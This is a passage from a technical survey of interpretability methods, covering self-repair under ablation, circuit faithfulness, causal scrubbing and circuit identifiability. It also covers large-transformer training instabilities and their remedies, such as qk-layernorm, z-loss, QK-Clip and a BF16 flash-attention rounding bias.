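In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

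They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. On 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt the later layers.

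Later layers compensated for the removal in two ways. An attention layer increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated.

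Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so that removing a useful head improved its prediction.

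Part of this repair needs no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its size. A useful head tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream smaller, and the division then enlarges everything that remains. If the scale falls from S to S′, then for a head in the last layer of a model with no MLP after it

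change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit drops by only 0.21, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, resampling lowered the scale on 91% of the tokens they examined, and zero ablation lowered it on all of them.

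A second mechanism of repair is that later components stop counteracting the head once it is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP layer, and that these neurons differ between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

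This kind of cancellation is common in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer partly reversed the one before it, and it reversed more when the earlier layer had written more strongly. Some apparent repair after a layer is removed may therefore be the next layer no longer cancelling that layer's output. This can't explain GPT-2's backup heads, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

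Rushing and Nanda offer another account of the backup heads. On more varied text, these heads copy names in the ordinary way. They may normally contribute little on Wang and colleagues' sentences because an earlier head has already done the task and its output signals this to later heads. On this view, several heads can do the task, and the first to detect that it is needed does it. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, which is evidence that the idea doesn't apply everywhere.

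Self-repair harms the search for circuits less than these numbers suggest, because a researcher mostly needs to know whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, and most of those few would still stand out if repair hid half their effect. The risk of missing a component is greatest for borderline ones and for those, like the name movers, whose removal is almost completely repaired.

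### When one ablation depends on another

Self-repair is one form of interaction between components. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured such interactions in the GPT-2 circuit by testing each head in two ways. They first ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. They then ran the model on the three-name sentence but replaced the head's output with its output from the normal sentence. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

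Spoiling the output of name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, but restoring it raised the difference by 2.58. The interaction is 0.29 − 2.58 = −2.29, and the negative sign means that the rest of the model can largely substitute for the head. Of all 144 heads, it ranks twelfth in importance when measured by spoiling and first when measured by restoring. However, restoring gives duplicate-token heads almost no importance, because a sentence with three different names contains no duplicate to detect and the heads that would use the signal are not working as usual. Ranking heads by either measure alone will therefore miss part of the circuit.

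Groups of heads interact too, so how much a group contributes depends on which other heads are still working. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

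In the same tests, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, which suggests they weren't acting as backups. Another, head 10.2, did act as a backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

Ablation can also mislead when no component reacts to any other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simple model in which components add up to a score whose sign decides the answer. The table gives an example with invented numbers. *Patching* means copying a component's value from another input.

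| Condition | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | +2 | +2 | +4 | Yes |
| Input B | −1 | −1 | −2 | No |
| Input B, component 1 patched from A | +2 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Input B, component 1 removed | 0 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Input A, component 1 removed | 0 | +2 | +2 | Yes |

Patching either component from A into B flips the answer, but removing either one does not, so each seems to determine the answer and yet be dispensable. Patching measures the difference between a component's values on the two inputs, while removal measures its value on one of them, and neither measurement bounds the other. Real components are rarely this independent. In small transformers that Khemais trained, the additive model predicted ablation effects less accurately the more the components interacted.

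### Damage that an average conceals

An ablation can do serious harm that the chosen measure misses. Morcos and colleagues had found that units in image-recognition networks that respond mainly to one class, such as one kind of scene, are no more important for overall accuracy than other units. This suggested that researchers were wasting their time studying units that look easy to interpret. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and looked at each class separately.

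In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by less than 0.14 points.

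The worst of 365 changes will look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. But chance would not explain why removing a bed unit hurt hostels and bedrooms in particular, and the classes that suffered most generally matched what the removed unit responded to. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy, and also found that removing a more selective unit tended to do more harm to its worst-affected class.

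### Testing a proposed circuit

Researchers check a circuit by doing the reverse of an ordinary ablation. They disable everything *outside* it and see how much of the behaviour remains. If m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, the *faithfulness* of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the score with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, without the m(∅) terms, and their 26 heads reached 87% of the full logit difference.

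If two circuits can each do a task alone, either one will get a perfect faithfulness score, so the score can't reveal that a backup is missing. When Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative name movers, the smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. They added a test of *completeness*, which disables the same heads in both the circuit and the whole model and checks whether the two still agree. Their circuit passed when they picked the heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was still incomplete.

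Causal scrubbing, developed by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, also tests a hypothesis about what each part computes. Suppose the hypothesis is that one component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its activation on (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the check succeeds on both. The algorithm works back from the output and makes every swap that the hypothesis allows. For components that supposedly don't matter, it swaps in activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

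The score is the share of the loss recovered, relative to a baseline that shuffles the model's outputs among the inputs. If the loss is 1 for the model, 4 for the baseline and 1.6 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 80% of the difference between the baseline and the model. When the researchers tested their own account of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the broad claims held up but some of the detailed ones did not. They warn that a wrong hypothesis can pass, for example if the swaps happen to destroy the correlations that would have exposed it.

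Such scores are hard to compare across papers that use different prompts, replacements and circuit sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that fixes the tasks and matched prompts, and measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. One of its scores is the average gap between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better.

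The most direct way to find a circuit is to ablate each connection separately and keep those with the largest effects. On the name-completion task, where lower scores are better, this method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Random circuits in Qwen-2.5 scored 0.72, and a faster method based on gradients scored 0.03. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the direct method ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of removing many connections at once.

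Circuits found with matched-prompt replacements score higher on the benchmark than those found with means or best constants. This is weak evidence that matched prompts are better in general, because the benchmark also uses matched-prompt replacements to score the circuits.

### Several circuits can pass

Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the only one that explains a network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation (*identifiability*). In networks small enough to check every candidate, they found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what it computed. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several matched it perfectly under intervention.

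Yavuz looked for the same problem in pretrained language models, using two-step questions. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to Simba's uncle. When Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model answered "Simba" instead. Across three models, this kind of patch made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, whereas patching random neurons never did.

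Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Four of the neurons were enough to flip the Lion King answer in Qwen3-1.7B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the model's preference on their own. Such pairs were more common when the model was initially less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. Inserting values from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so the neurons do not carry only "Simba".

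If many circuits can pass, the one a researcher reports may depend on choices that seem unimportant. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reran the search for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. It varied the search method, the replacement value, the score, the size threshold and the prompts. Fewer than half of the combinations yielded a circuit, and the median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers.

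The 4% exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and a tiny circuit can't overlap much with a huge one. In a fairer comparison, between circuits of the same size, pairs still differed 27% of the time on whether the behaviour lay in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches do find something real, but two competent analysts studying this one model and task could easily report different mechanisms. Most of the variation in circuit size came from the combination of the replacement value and the prompts that supplied it.

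## Large-model training failures reproduced in small models

Component ablations require a trained network, and some training runs fail before producing one. Teams training large transformers have reported *divergence*, in which the loss rises and does not recover, under settings that were stable in smaller models. Large runs cost too much to repeat for an ablation study.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced two known training failures of large models in small ones. They trained language models similar to GPT-2, with 2.4 million to 4.8 billion parameters, and raised the learning rate as high as 0.3. Dehghani and colleagues had seen the first failure in an image model with 22 billion parameters, and Chowdhery and colleagues had seen the second in Google's PaLM language model. The remedies those teams had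 used also worked in the small models.

### Attention logits that grow too large

An attention head computes each logit from two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k:

z = q · k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each list. Suppose a head's logits for three positions are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the queries and keys each become 3.2 times longer, the logits become roughly 20, 10 and 0, and the first position gets over 99.99% of the weight. Dehghani and colleagues saw logits grow until heads attended to a single token, and training became unstable.

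Their remedy, *qk-layernorm* or QK-Norm, normalizes both lists before the head multiplies them:

z = LN(q) · LN(k) / √d

LN stands for LayerNorm, which rescales a list so that the root mean square of its entries is 1. Each list then has Euclidean length √d, so z can't exceed √d. For a head with 64 entries the limit is 8, however large the weights that produce the queries and keys. Most versions also multiply the entries by learned factors called gains, so the logits can still exceed this limit, but only if the gains grow.

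Wortsman and colleagues found that models without qk-layernorm diverged at high learning rates, and that larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones. With qk-layernorm, even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

### Output logits that drift away from zero

The second failure occurs in the network's final softmax, which gives token i, with logit y_i, the probability

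p_i = e^(y_i) / Z, where Z = Σ_j e^(y_j)

The log-probability of output i is log p_i = y_i − log Z, where y_i is its logit and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the output logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes log Z by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not stop the logits from drifting together. In a 2.4-million-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training, whereas attention logits grow early.

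Chowdhery and colleagues' remedy, the *z-loss*, adds a penalty for the drift:

total loss = cross-entropy + 0.0001 × (log Z)²

With the z-loss, a drift of log Z from 0 to −10 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but a drift to −100 adds 1, which is large for a language model. Wortsman and colleagues used qk-layernorm in every model in this experiment, so growing attention logits could not explain the failure. Without weight decay, the failure appeared at every model size they tested, and the z-loss resolved it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

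### Measuring sensitivity to the learning rate

To compare models and remedies, Wortsman and colleagues summarized each set of runs in one number, the *learning-rate sensitivity*:

S = average over η of [min(L(η), L₀) − L*]

L(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, L₀ is the loss before training, and L* is the lowest final loss across the seven learning rates tested. Those rates were 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

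Suppose the best loss is 3.0, five runs reach it, and two diverge. An untrained model that gives equal probability to all 32,101 tokens in their vocabulary has a loss of about 10.4. The formula caps the diverged runs at that value, so each contributes 7.4 and the others contribute nothing:

S = (5 × 0 + 2 × 7.4) / 7 ≈ 2.1

Without the cap, a single run with an enormous loss could dominate the average.

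The measure can mislead. A network that learns nothing at any learning rate scores a perfect 0, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend also looking at the full curve of loss against learning rate. The score also loses its meaning if an intervention changes what the learning rate does. Chance can also change the score a great deal, since a third diverged run in the example would raise S to 3.2. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows four runs of one 1.3-billion-parameter model on partly random text that differ only in their seed, and two of them diverged.

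### Ablations that separate the causes

An attention logit is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so it can grow because the vectors get longer or because they point in more similar directions. Wortsman and colleagues measured both and found that the vectors got longer, while their alignment did not account for the growth. They suggest that attention logits become too large before anything else does because the logits depend on the product of two sets of weights. Doubling both the query and key weights quadruples the logits, whereas doubling the weights of an ordinary layer only doubles its output.

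They also replaced the softmax with a function that handles each position separately, so that increasing one position's weight no longer reduces the others. The instability still occurred, so the failure does not require attention to collapse onto one token, although such a collapse may still do damage in ordinary transformers.

Most of their other experiments kept qk-layernorm in place and asked what else affects sensitivity.

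| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value | Lower sensitivity, most clearly in larger models |
| Weight decay that does not depend on the learning rate | Lower sensitivity |
| More layers | Sensitivity rises faster than with wider layers |
| μParam, which adjusts the learning rate to each layer's width | Best learning rate stays the same across sizes, but sensitivity is no lower |
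| Half or twice as many steps | Little change |
| Batches two or four times as large | Little change |

The weight decay result also reveals a confound in common software, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate. An experimenter who raises the rate therefore unintentionally strengthens the decay too. Wortsman and colleagues separated the two by default.

When that experiment was repeated without qk-layernorm, attention-logit growth became more frequent in larger models, whether they were deeper or wider. The greater effect of depth therefore does not mean that depth causes the attention failure.

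### Predicting a failure in a larger model

Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 of 100,000 training steps. Every run in which it exceeded about 10,000 later diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating this logit to model size. From the curve for a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 at the next model size. They trained that model, which had 4.8 billion parameters and no qk-layernorm. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

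This is good evidence because the prediction was made before the experiment, and the size changed while the learning rate stayed fixed. But it is only one prediction at one learning rate, and it required runs at several smaller sizes. The threshold also varies between setups; Zhang and colleagues found one of about 4,000 for high learning rates.

High logits could be just a symptom of some other problem, so Wortsman and colleagues also induced them directly. They rescaled the queries and keys in a 10-million-parameter model to hold the largest logit near a chosen value. Learning got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or MLP layers, which can only predict each token from the one before it. Large logits are therefore enough to ruin learning in a small model.

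Following such trends also revealed a poorly documented problem. Adam divides each update by the gradient size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. As models and learning rates grew, gradients shrank to about the size of ε, which made the updates too small. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ caused divergence.

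### Do size and learning rate cause the same failure?

The method assumes that a small model with a high learning rate fails for the same reason as a large model with an ordinary one. The evidence for this is that both show the same internal signs, the same remedies work on both, and the learning rate that causes divergence falls steadily as models grow, with no sign of a separate failure that begins at a certain size.

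The success of the remedies is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it looks. Qk-layernorm limits the logits whatever is making them grow, so its success in both small and large models shows that large logits are part of both failures, but not that they grew for the same reason. The idea that logits depend on two sets of weights explains why attention fails first, but it also leaves open why a larger model should have larger logits at the same learning rate.

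Size and learning rate are also hard to separate in practice. Training with very large batches usually requires higher learning rates, and *MERIT* (2025) found the same sharp rise in attention logits in GPT models trained this way.

Zhang and colleagues compared divergence caused by noisy data with divergence caused by high learning rates. They inserted random tokens into clean text and trained 540-million-parameter models without qk-layernorm, using 20 seeds for each condition. They trained other models on clean text at higher learning rates, chosen so that both groups diverged about equally often. Divergence began when the largest attention logit passed about 1,800 with noisy data, compared with 4,000 with high learning rates. Raising the learning rate also made the parameters steadily larger, but adding noise did not. Two runs can therefore have similar loss curves but diverge for different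 reasons, so a researcher who wants to use a small model to explain a large run should first compare the two runs' internal measurements.

Output logits can also drift at a low learning rate. Marin, an open-source project that publishes its training records, was lowering the rate from 0.00017 to 0.000017 at the end of training an 8-billion-parameter model when the training loss began to rise slowly. Resetting the optimizer and removing weight decay did not help. The team then found that the weights of the output layer were growing very rapidly, and a z-loss with the usual coefficient of 0.0001 fixed the problem. The late onset and the remedy match the small-model failure. But the learning rate was ten to a hundred times lower than it had been earlier in the run, so the failure does not require a high rate at the time it occurs.

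Stability in a small model does not guarantee stability in a larger one. In *YuLan-Mini*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) chose initial weights that kept a 50-million-parameter model stable, but training was unstable when they used the same configuration for their full 2.4-billion-parameter model. They later trained a 200-million-parameter model with a deliberately high learning rate of 0.01 to expose such problems.

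Wortsman and colleagues limited their claims to slow divergence and did not study fast spikes, in which the loss jumps and often recovers. Other research links those spikes to steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss, and to Adam's outdated running estimate of the gradient's size. The small-model experiments give no reason to expect qk-layernorm to prevent these spikes.

### How the remedies have fared in large runs

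Adding qk-layernorm ended the fast spikes in Marin's 2025 training run of a 32-billion-parameter model. Marin had started without it because its 8-billion model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had been stable. The loss spiked repeatedly, even after the team limited the size of gradients and updates and skipped steps with unusually large updates. After about 80,000 steps, the loss spiked and did not fully recover. Rebuilding the optimizer's state helped for a few thousand steps, and changing the optimizer only delayed the problem.

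The team then added qk-layernorm to the partly trained model and resumed training. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes did not return during the 2.7 trillion tokens of that phase. The team also re-warmed the learning rate, so this was not a clean ablation. But restarting alone probably did not solve the problem, since earlier restarts had failed, and the z-loss had been on from the beginning. The stable 70-billion trial shows that size alone does not cause the failure.

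The choice of optimizer can also make attention logits grow. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, makes each update equally strong in all the directions it changes. The *Kimi K2* (2025) report describes a 53-billion-parameter model trained with Muon whose attention logits soon passed 1,000. Such growth was less common with Adam. The report suggests that Muon's updates may be more likely to reinforce directions in which the weights are already large.

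They could not easily use qk-layernorm, because their type of attention saves memory by never storing the full keys when the model is in use, so they developed *QK-Clip*. After each update, it checks whether a head's largest logit S exceeds a limit τ. If so, it shrinks the head's query and key weights enough to multiply its logits by τ/S. With a limit of 100 and a logit of 400, QK-Clip halves both the query and key weights of an ordinary head, which brings the logit back to 100.

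The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. QK-Clip acted on 12.7% of the attention heads during the first 70,000 steps and on none after that. The team did not train a second full-size model without QK-Clip, so they don't know how unstable training would have been. In a pair of 3-billion-parameter models, even a limit of 30 had a negligible effect on the loss, so the clipping probably does little harm.

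Others have since used QK-Clip, including *Motif 3* (2026), which raised the limit from 100 to 200 for training on long texts. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found a way to apply normalization to the memory-saving attention after all. In models with 400 million parameters, normalization kept the logits lower than QK-Clip did and produced fewer large gradient spikes.

Limiting attention logits does not prevent every failure at high learning rates. *Musec* (2026) tested Muon with QK-Clip on three small language models. At the highest rate, two failed to converge, and the third ended with a much worse loss than a competing method achieved. A high learning rate evidently causes several failures at once, which is another reason to check internal measurements before matching a small model's failure to a large model's.

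The details of the normalization also matter:

- **Which entries it covers.** Some models normalize the queries of all heads in a layer together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that attention logits still grew when a model with this design trained with Muon, because a few heads could become very large while the layer's total stayed fixed. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth, with all other settings unchanged. The report attributes the failure to an interaction between Muon and the shared normalization. Wortsman and colleagues had already found that separate normalization worked slightly better in small models.
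- **Whether it has gains.** In a model for tables of data, described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), qk-layernorm prevented the abrupt rise in loss seen without it. But the learned gains and another learned scale kept growing, and the gradients eventually grew as well. The developers removed both from the final model.

The evidence for the z-loss is less consistent. Hu and colleagues found no significant effect in their ablations but kept it. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeated the small-model experiment on models with 16 to 221 million parameters and found that models with the z-loss still diverged occasionally at the highest learning rates. It also points out similar cases in the original results.

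They also propose a cause for the drift. The final layer computes each logit as y_i = e_i · h, where h is the network's final internal state and e_i is a list of weights for token i. The average logit is therefore μ · h, where μ is the average of all the e_i. Earlier work had shown that Adam tends to push all the e_i in a common direction, which makes μ large. Stollenwerk and colleagues subtracted μ from every e_i after each step. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any benefit must come from smaller rounding errors. The table gives the learning-rate sensitivity of models that use separate weights for reading and predicting tokens.

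| Parameters | No remedy | Z-loss | Subtracting μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.235 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.109 | 0.061 |

Subtracting μ did better than the z-loss at every size, which supports the proposed cause. Stollenwerk and colleagues expect the advantage to carry over to large models, but the largest model they tested has 221 million parameters.

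Qk-layernorm is now common in large language models, but it has drawbacks. It increased training time by 34% in tests by Hu and colleagues, who left it out and stabilized their model by other means. It may also discard useful information. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) argues that the length of a query controls how sharply a head focuses, and the length of a key controls how strongly a token attracts attention. The paper's alternative encodes these lengths in bounded periodic functions. In models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters, this method achieved a lower loss than either ordinary attention or qk-layernorm.

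## One loss explosion traced to rounding errors

For more than two years, people who trained GPT-2 with nanoGPT, an open-source codebase, reported a failure that nobody could explain. When they combined *flash attention*, a memory-saving way to compute attention, with a 16-bit number format called BF16, the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. Switching to ordinary attention or 32-bit numbers prevented the failure but made training less efficient. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the failure to biased rounding in a single sum inside the attention calculation by replacing one piece of the calculation at a time and checking whether training still failed.

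### BF16 and flash attention

A BF16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. A 32-bit number covers about the same range but has 23 bits for its fraction. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart. The gap doubles at each power of two, so between 128 and 256 it is 1. The computer rounds each result to the nearest BF16 number. A result exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers goes to the one whose last bit is 0, so ties round up about as often as down.

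An attention head that processes N tokens has up to N² attention weights. Ordinary attention stores them all. Flash attention works through them in blocks, a technique called tiling, and keeps only the output and a summary of each row of weights. It then recomputes the weights to compute the gradient during training.

The gradient calculation also contains a shortcut. Let P_Tj be the weight that position T gives to position j, and let v_j be the *value*, the list of numbers that j passes on. The output at T is O_T = Σ_j P_Tj v_j. If a d before a quantity means the gradient of the loss with respect to it, the gradient for the product of query T and key j is

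dS_Tj = α P_Tj (dP_Tj − δ_T)

where α is a fixed scaling factor and dP_Tj = dO_T · v_j. The term δ_T is the weighted average of dP_Tj over all positions j, and it has two equivalent formulas:

δ_T = Σ_j P_Tj dP_Tj = dO_T · O_T

Flash attention uses the second, because it needs only the saved output. In BF16, however, the saved output contains a rounding error.

### Replacing one piece at a time

Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in GPT-2 small, which takes little enough compute to retrain many times that they did not need a toy version. Because the failure takes thousands of steps to appear and may depend on the data, they recorded the batches from a run that failed and replayed them in the same order in every later run. With fresh batches, a run might have avoided the failure by chance, and they could have wrongly credited whatever they had just changed.

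| Change | Training | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence as one block | Fails | Tiling is not the cause |
| Use flash attention in layer 2 only | Fails | Flash attention in this layer is enough to cause the failure |
| Use ordinary attention in layer 2 only | Stable | The failure needs flash attention in this layer |
| Compute δ with the first formula | Stable | The error enters through δ |
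| Recompute the output in 32 bits when calculating δ | Stable | The saved output is at fault |
| Compute the output in 32 bits from the start | Stable | Same conclusion |
| Do so for six of the 12 heads only | Stable | Errors in these heads are necessary |
| Compute only the sum of weights times values in 32 bits | Stable | The error arises in this sum |

They chose layer 2 because its *spectral norm*, the most a weight matrix can stretch an input, had jumped. The six heads also had unusually large spectral norms. A run that protected the other six heads instead would have been a useful control.

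Only the test of layer 2 covers both necessity and sufficiency. The later substitutions show that removing the error prevents the failure, but not that the error alone would produce it. One could test sufficiency by adding a one-sided error to δ in a run that otherwise uses 32-bit attention.

The fixes might also have worked by luck. Qiu and Yao cite earlier research in which about 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged when trained purely in BF16, so a small change to the arithmetic might be enough to prevent a failure. But the tiling test also changed the arithmetic, and the run still failed. Five different ways of removing the same error all worked, which would be a surprising coincidence if luck were the explanation. However, to save time, Qiu and Yao identified failing set-ups with an early-warning measure, so some of the verdicts may be based on that measure instead of a full explosion.

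### Why the errors accumulate

Suppose δ_T is too large by e_T. Every dS_Tj in that row is then off by −α e_T P_Tj. The gradient for the query is Σ_j dS_Tj k_j, where k_j is the key at position j, so it is off by −α e_T m_T. Here m_T = Σ_j P_Tj k_j is the average key, weighted by attention. The query weights W_Q turn each input x_T into a query, and the error in their gradient is

error in dW_Q = −α Σ_T e_T (m_Tᵀ x_T)

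Each m_Tᵀ x_T is a *rank-one matrix*, meaning its rows are all multiples of a single row. Qiu and Yao found that these matrices looked alike across tokens and training steps. For example, tokens 50 and 718 had similar columns for the same two input features, at steps 6,610 and 6,619. If R is the common pattern, the error is roughly −αR Σ_T e_T.

The damage therefore depends on whether the e_T cancel. Over 1,024 tokens, errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, but errors that share a sign add up to 1,024. Between steps 6,580 and 6,680, shortly before the explosion, the sum was consistently positive. Each update pushed the query weights in a similar direction, so their spectral norm grew until training broke down.

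### Why the sums round one way

The error e_T is the product of dO_T and the error in the saved output. Qiu and Yao found that at token 718, both factors tended to be negative in output features 20 and 29, which makes the product positive. They still had to explain why the saved output was too negative.

The softmax subtracts the largest score in each row before taking exponentials, so the top position has an unnormalized weight of e⁰ = 1. If two positions tie for the top score, both have a weight of exactly 1, and the weighted sum consists of those two values plus many tiny terms. Most of the values in feature 20 were negative, so most of the terms were too.

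*Low-Precision Attention May Have Biased Rounding Errors* (Su, 2025) gives the clearest account of what happens next. The sum of two BF16 numbers with the same sign and scale is either another BF16 number or halfway between two. The rule for ties rounds about as many halfway sums up as down, but adding a tiny term of the same sign makes them all round in the same direction. The table shows this for sums between 2 and 4, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart.

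| Two large terms | Exact sum | Rounded sum | Error | Rounded sum with 0.001 added | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0078 + 1.0313 | 2.0391 (halfway) | 2.0313 | −0.0078 | 2.0469 | +0.0068 |
| 1.0234 + 1.0313 | 2.0547 (halfway) | 2.0625 | +0.0078 | 2.0625 | +0.0068 |
| 1.0156 + 1.0313 | 2.0469 | 2.0469 | 0 | 2.0469 | −0.0010 |

The rounding errors cancel without the extra term and average about +0.004 with it. For negative numbers the errors are negative, so the sum comes out too negative. In Qiu and Yao's own example, the exact sum was −4.70399, just past −4.703125, the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 values, so it was rounded to −4.71875.

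A weight slightly below 1 does not cause this bias. The product of such a weight and a value has many more binary digits, so the sum rarely falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the rounding goes both ways.

### A minimal repair

Qiu and Yao removed the weights of exactly 1 by shifting all the scores in a row by the same amount. The shift scales every weight by the same factor, which the final division cancels, so the softmax is unchanged in exact arithmetic. When a row's top score r occurs more than once, they subtract βr from every score if r is positive, with β greater than 1, and nothing if r is negative. With a tied top score of 2 and β = 7, for example, the top weights become e⁻¹², or about 0.000006.

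Training with β = 7 remained stable. This test is more specific than switching to 32 bits, because the calculation stays in BF16 and only the rows with ties change. Subtracting a small fixed amount from every row does not work, because it makes the weights round consistently in one direction.

Qiu and Yao attribute the repair's success to the absence of weights equal to 1. According to Su, the shift makes the tiny terms so small that they vanish, and the rule for ties then works again. Training would become stable under either explanation, so the repair's success does not distinguish between them.

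Qiu and Yao also found tied top scores and similar rank-one tables in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model from Meta, so the conditions for the bias are evidently not unique to GPT-2. But Llama-3.1-8B completed its training, so these conditions do not guarantee that training will fail.

### Cause or symptom

In GPT-2, ties for the top score became more common before the loss exploded, which fits the explanation. But the bias arises only when attention concentrates on a few tokens, and Su asks whether a model in that state is already collapsing. In a small model that trained normally, the top token received less than 20% of the attention on average. If concentrated attention is the underlying problem, better rounding might suppress the explosion but leave the model damaged.

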